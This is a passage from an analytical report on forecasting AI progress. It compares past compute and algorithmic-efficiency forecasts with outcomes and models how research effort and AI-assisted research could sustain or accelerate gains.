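Some of the participants' forecasts for the end of 2024 were already inaccurate in 2023, Hadshar found by comparing their answers on hardware prices and the cost of the largest training run with Epoch AI's estimates. The record cost of a training run cannot fall, so the forecast of that cost must have been too low. The participants did worse than Cotra, although they had two more years of data and a shorter period to forecast.

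The tournament's question about algorithms was how much more efficient image-recognition training would become relative to AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. This was the same measure that had misled Cotra, and even a perfect forecast of it would not have shown how quickly language models were improving.

Slow trends explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. In the main tournament, their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100 was 2.75%, while the experts' was 19%. Growth that fast is one sign of transformative AI, to which Cotra's model gave a 60% probability with the superforecasters' own inputs. They evidently doubted that enough computation would produce transformative AI, or that it would speed up the economy so much. The data on training costs cannot settle either question.

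### Multiplying three trends

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, used the same three inputs much more simply, by multiplying estimated gains from algorithms, budgets and hardware over the decade to 2030. The table converts these gains to yearly rates and compares them with the more recent estimates from earlier sections.

| Input | Forecast gain, 2020–2030 | Per year | Later estimates, per year |
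|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100–1,000x | 1.6x–2.0x | about 3x |
| Budgets | 1,000–10,000x | 2.0x–2.5x | 3.5x |
| Hardware | 8–13x | 1.2x–1.3x | 1.3x–1.5x |
| Total | 800,000–130 million x | 3.9x–6.5x | about 15x |

All three forecasts have been too low so far, so their errors have not cancelled out. At 15x a year, effective compute grows 11 million-fold in six years, and at Crox's 10.7x it grows 1.5 million-fold. Both figures are already within the range the post gave for 2030. The post's budget multiple was also larger than its own estimates support. It estimated that GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million and that the largest runs in 2030 would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, an increase of about 220 to 2,200 times.

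OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. The author calculated that if budgets alone had to sustain that pace, a single run would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2025. The author therefore rejected the trend and estimated what companies might be willing to pay, using Alphabet's research budget and the size of markets such as translation. This gave a better forecast than extending the trend would have.

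In the comments, a critic objected that the measured efficiency gains came from tasks researchers had already solved. Once people know a good solution, they can find more efficient ways to reach it, but this doesn't necessarily help with an unsolved problem. The objection was an early version of the distinction between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. The author agreed to put less weight on algorithmic progress and later added a note expressing less confidence in it. The reasoning was good, but the revision made the forecast worse, because algorithmic progress in language models turned out to be faster than the original estimate.

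To connect effective compute with ability, the post used Gwern's rough estimate that GPT-3's methods would need 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as a person. By the rates above, leading models passed that point in about 2025 or 2026. But predicting text is only loosely related to doing a job, so even an exactly correct forecast of compute could have been of little use in predicting what the models would do. The author removed a second extrapolation, based on GPT-3's benchmark scores, after readers pointed out mistakes in how it related model size to compute.

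### Epoch AI's projections of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Epoch AI extended the trend in training compute directly, without forecasting spending and prices separately. Compute had been doubling every six months since about 2010, and every 20 months before that. The projection assumed that growth would gradually slow to the earlier pace, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. It gave 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast growth could last about 8 more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years.

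| Year | Projected compute of the largest model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³² FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁴ |

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about six times the central projection for that year, well above the projected interval, and roughly equal to the bottom of the interval for 2030. If the projection refers to January, half a year of growth would explain only a factor of two of the sixfold difference.

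Epoch AI's method probably made the interval too narrow. Its simulations varied the growth rate and the date of the slowdown, but each simulated path was otherwise smooth. They therefore included the error from misjudging the pace but left out the new shocks in Farmer and Lafond's formula, which matter most over short periods. Epoch AI also estimated the growth rate from all the notable models in its data, although the largest model in any year is by definition an exception.

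Epoch AI described its numbers as projections of past trends, not predictions, and left out algorithmic progress. On those projections, compute would reach the middle of Cotra's anchors in 2046. If algorithms also improved by 3x a year from 2020, effective compute would reach that point in about 2031. A forecaster who used 2046 as a timeline for AI would have made a far larger error than the one in the compute projection.

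A 2023 model by Epoch AI included algorithmic progress along with spending and hardware. It gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance of it by 2030. The range was wide, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2084 or never. The model started from the 2.5x a year that Erdil and Besiroglu had found for algorithmic progress in image recognition, then allowed for faster or slower progress in language models.

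The capability step in this model used a scaling law to estimate how much text an expert would have to read to tell an AI's writing from a person's. If the writing stayed indistinguishable for the length of a scientific paper, the AI might be able to do scientific work. An ideal statistician could detect small differences sooner than a human judge, so the calculation needs a factor for how much slower people are. Based on a poll of its own staff, Epoch AI set the factor's median at 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. It called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model, and better data on chips or spending would not narrow the range.

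### A forecast halfway through its term

*Situational Awareness*, a 2026 scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name. Aschenbrenner expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow 10x a year. An audit cited in the scorecard found this forecast roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the predicted trend, which is a factor of about three, or six months of growth at the predicted rate. Investment grew faster than he had projected.

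He predicted less accurately how methods would spread. He expected leading American companies to keep their algorithms secret and open models to fall behind. According to the scorecard, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. He could not have predicted this from growth in total effective compute, which does not measure how quickly competitors can copy or rediscover a method.

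His best-known prediction was that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The scorecard leaves this open. In mid-2026 agents were good at coding, but none had shown that it could carry out a whole research project alone. The compute forecast had been on track for two years by then, but that was not enough to tell whether the prediction about researchers would come true.

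## What keeps the trends going and what could change them

Chips have improved steadily only because research effort grew exponentially, and progress in AI software seems to depend on research effort in a similar way. Progress should therefore slow if that effort grows more slowly, and could speed up if AI systems take over much of the research.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. They collected the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, and used patents to estimate how much of it went to semiconductors. They divided the total by the average income of male college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This "effective number of researchers" grew 18-fold between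 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years. Transistor counts kept growing at the same percentage rate, so each effective researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to that rate as in 1971. The published version (2020) also reports the 18-fold increase.

The increase in research ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on whose research is counted. It is about 350-fold for Intel alone, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the industry's.

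The main objection to this measure of effort is that it uses research budgets rather than a headcount. Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, that these budgets also pay for equipment and materials. If equipment prices rose faster than salaries, the same money bought less research and the measure exaggerates the growth in effort. But this would explain the whole increase only if the average price of everything chip researchers use had risen 18 times as much as salaries. Clancy also cites Kressel, who notes that chip companies have put much of their research into energy efficiency and other improvements that a transistor count misses, so the fall in productivity was probably smaller than it looks.

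Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that research takes years to produce results, whereas Bloom and colleagues compared each year's progress with the same year's researchers. The objection would matter if the delay had changed. If the delay stayed the same while effort grew steadily, using earlier research spending would lower the effort figure by the same percentage in every year, and the 18-fold change would remain.

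A more basic dispute is about what counts as progress. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the number of transistors added to a chip each year was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. By that measure, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive. This is a fair objection to the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, and they say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be more accurate. But a forecaster who extends a doubling time needs to know what it takes to sustain percentage growth. Clancy finds considerable agreement that steady percentage growth in chips, crops, medicine and company performance has generally required more and more research.

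### How research effort affects efficiency

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard model of innovation to AI. In a simple form, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more effort goes into it, and β describes how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises. If effort stayed the same, A would keep rising and its growth rate would fall. Growth is steady only when effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, which happens when

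growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ / β.

These are continuous growth rates, so the yearly factor for efficiency is the yearly factor for effort raised to the power r. If r is 1.6 and effort doubles every year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.6, or about 3, each year. If the growth rate of effort halves, so that effort grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, efficiency growth eventually falls to a factor of 1.41^1.6, or about 1.7, a year.

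If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow only gradually. When λ is 1, efficiency is proportional to total past research raised to the power r, which is Wright's law with research in place of production. If effort has long been doubling every year, all past research equals only about 1.4 years of work at today's level, so constant effort would still add a lot to the total at first.

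| Effort from now on | Efficiency gain in the fifth year | Total gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 3.0x | 256x |
| Grows 1.41x a year | 1.9x | 42x |
| Stays at today's level | 1.3x | 11x |

Estimating r for AI requires the growth rates of efficiency and effort. Cunningham and colleagues count three kinds of effort: human researchers, the compute used for experiments, and the compute that AI systems use when they help with research. They would like to weight each by its share of spending, but developers don't publish those shares. The total staff of leading developers grew about 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year, so they assume effort grows 3x a year. With efficiency also growing 3x a year, r is 1.

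Other plausible figures give very different results.

| Efficiency growth per year | r if effort grows 2x a year | r if effort grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 |

For chips, r is about 5, since transistor counts grew at a continuous rate of 35% a year while research effort grew at just under 7%. Chip makers sustained Moore's law for decades while doubling their research effort only once a decade. AI developers have been doubling theirs in a year or less, which they cannot do for long. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 1.2 million after five years.

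### Money, power and chips

Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, though they warn that data since 2024 are scarce. Much of the growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about five and a half years.

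AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, and some companies, such as Anthropic, have grown much faster. But developers still rely mainly on outside investors to pay for their research and computing. Investors can fund spending that grows faster than revenue for a while if they expect large profits later, but spending growth could slow abruptly if those expectations change. Over a longer period, spending on AI cannot keep growing several-fold a year in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year.

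The power a training run needs depends on its total computation, its length and the efficiency of the chips. If training compute grows 5x a year while chips become 1.4x more efficient and runs last 1.4x longer, power use grows by

5 / (1.4 × 1.4) ≈ 2.6x a year.

Power use would grow about a hundredfold in five years, so if a training run draws 100 megawatts today, its counterpart five years from now would draw roughly 10 gigawatts. This assumes that runs also keep getting longer. If developers stopped lengthening them, power use would have to grow 3.6x a year to sustain the same growth in compute.

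Data centres also face local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of cancelled projects over three years.

The supply of chips looks less restrictive for now. Because training runs are also getting longer, training compute can grow 5x a year if computing speed grows about 3.6x a year, which is only slightly faster than the world's total capacity is growing. Developers can cover this difference for several years by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest runs. But capacity will grow more slowly if factories cannot keep up with orders, as has already happened with high-bandwidth memory.

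A slowdown in computing would slow the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to improve algorithms. Suppose salaries make up a third of research effort and compute the rest, roughly the split one estimate found for the cost of developing models. If staff grows 2.5x a year and research compute 3.3x, effort grows about 3x. If research compute growth then falls to 1.5x, effort grows only 1.8x a year. With r at 1, efficiency growth eventually falls from 3x to 1.8x as well. If training compute growth also slows from 5x to 1.5x, the growth of effective compute falls from 15x a year to 2.7x. A forecast that kept algorithmic progress at 3x would have put it at 4.5x.

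### Experiments that need computation

In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of the models it released, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates from the original papers how much computation their inventors used to develop them.

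Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount used grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). The speed of the hardware that researchers used grew 2.1x a year. A dollar buys only about 1.3x more computation each year, so cheaper chips explain little of this growth. The cost of the computation behind a typical innovation must therefore have nearly doubled every year.

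However, researchers may have used more computation because they had more, not because they needed it. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, less than a ten-millionth of the compute for Grok 4. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation. Many of these give the same mathematical result more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check them, though some had to test them on many chips.

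Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures leave out unsuccessful experiments and later tests on larger models, both of which can require a lot of computation. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so the half that needed more computation could account for most of the gain. If the trend continues, by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, so tight limits may matter more than they did in the past.

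A shortage of computation would slow research less if more or better researchers could make up for it. Whitfill and a co-author tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computation from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive.

Some algorithmic gains grow with scale, such as the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, so compute could limit progress even if experiments were free. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T also rises. Real progress is probably less restricted, but researchers could still have excellent algorithms that they cannot yet use. Cunningham and colleagues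 also suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at a fixed scale instead.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could make research effort grow much faster than a company could hire people. At the extreme, AI systems do all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do with the same chips. Each further doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as much effort is available. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

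2^(1/r) / 2.

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months |

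Cunningham and colleagues call the first case a self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without any growth in human staff or computation. Chip progress never accelerated this way, although r for chips is about 5, because better chips did not automatically produce a proportionate increase in chip research.

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to about 26 months, after which the equation predicts infinite efficiency, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because each round of improvement takes time. If researchers need three months to develop and train a better model before it can help with the next, a new generation cannot arrive every week. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

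Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, according to Ho. Some assume that efficiency grows 3x a year, and Ho expects that using his own estimate of 10x would raise them several-fold. In the model, however, they would only about double if everything else stayed the same, because the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. Ho also thinks the published estimates attribute too much of the efficiency gains to research effort, since some came from larger training runs. On balance, he thinks an explosive acceleration is less likely than he did before examining the evidence, but he still puts the chance of efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a single year at something like 15%.

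### Data and other limits on the loop

Running out of data could also interrupt the feedback. Developers have already used much of the best public text, and further gains from better data may depend on human experts demonstrating their skills. In its essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that this could significantly delay when AI systems match people at AI research. Plenty of code is available for training, but far less material shows how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run.

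Forethought does not expect data to stop an acceleration once it begins, because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments and some better algorithms need less of it. But it expects two problems. First, once AI systems surpass the best human experts, developers can no longer improve the training data by copying experts' work, so the systems will have to produce better examples themselves. Second, AI systems will invent techniques that no textbook or public code explains. They might understand these poorly, whereas they could learn about Transformers from millions of human-written pages.

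According to Forethought, data problems slow every stage of progress by about the same proportion, so each stage can still be shorter than the last. For example, stages of 12, 9 and 6.75 months would become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months if each took 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by a third with each stage, every stage in this example would take the same time and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons why the difficulty might not keep growing, such as AI systems producing better examples by thinking for longer, but nobody has observed how data quality improves beyond the human level. Forethought also concedes that r could halve if training compute stopped growing, because some gains depend on scale. An r of 1.6 would then fall to 0.8, and progress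 would slow down instead of accelerating.

The acceleration might also be confined to one part of the work. If two steps of training each use half the computation, and AI systems make one of them 100 times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress to produce growth spurts, in which efficiency improves quickly until the neglected part accounts for most of the computation. Some improvements, such as using more of a chip's peak speed, also have a fixed limit.

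If progress stays fastest on tasks that a computer can check, including parts of AI research, gains in measured efficiency could accelerate while the economic effects lag. But the lag might not last, since a system built to optimise narrow tasks could find a learning method that works on a much wider range of tasks.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They estimated that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires about 15% more effective compute. With r at 1, a 15% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by 15%, which is enough for another point. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each new point raises research effort by more than 15%.

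Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with a rough estimate of what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the feedback was too weak to reach the threshold.

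The threshold changes with r, however.

| r | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.6 | 10% |
| 2.1 | 7% |

At an r of 1.6, the 9% estimate would be just below the threshold, and at 2.1 it would be above it. But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not make experiments run faster. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. That is well below the threshold even when r is 2.1.

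The average can also hide a recent change. Most of the gain probably came with the newest models, so the latest points may have added much more than the early ones. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Measurements from the laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues also collected several other measurements of AI's contribution to research, most of them from the developers themselves.

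| Measurement | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity reported by Anthropic's staff | about 4x | people may misjudge their own gains |
| METR survey of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | also self-reported |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8x between 2024 and mid-2026 | more code need not mean more progress |
| Research decisions in which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | covers one part of research |
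| Share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding models | up 100-fold in six months | measures use, not results |

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them deserve particular caution. In a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools slowed the developers down, though the developers believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown no longer describes current systems, but the trial is still a reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

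The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding models grew 100-fold. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of the period, and an increase of that size cannot happen again. The increase also complicates the estimate of r, because effort may now be growing faster than the 3x a year that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

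Tests of research ability also give mixed results. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but the models often fail at complex debugging.

METR found that Anthropic's capability index has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025. This is more direct evidence of acceleration, because the index measures the models rather than their users' impressions. But even if METR is right to attribute most of the change to AI-assisted research, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining, because Anthropic was still adding staff and chips. Testing this would require knowing how fast its models would have improved with a fixed budget.

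Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems, and how much computation they used to train their recent models. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments that randomly vary how much labour and computation research teams get. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

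Until then, forecasts of an acceleration rest largely on judgement. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system that could build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since a system might be able to build its successor without tripling the rate of progress.
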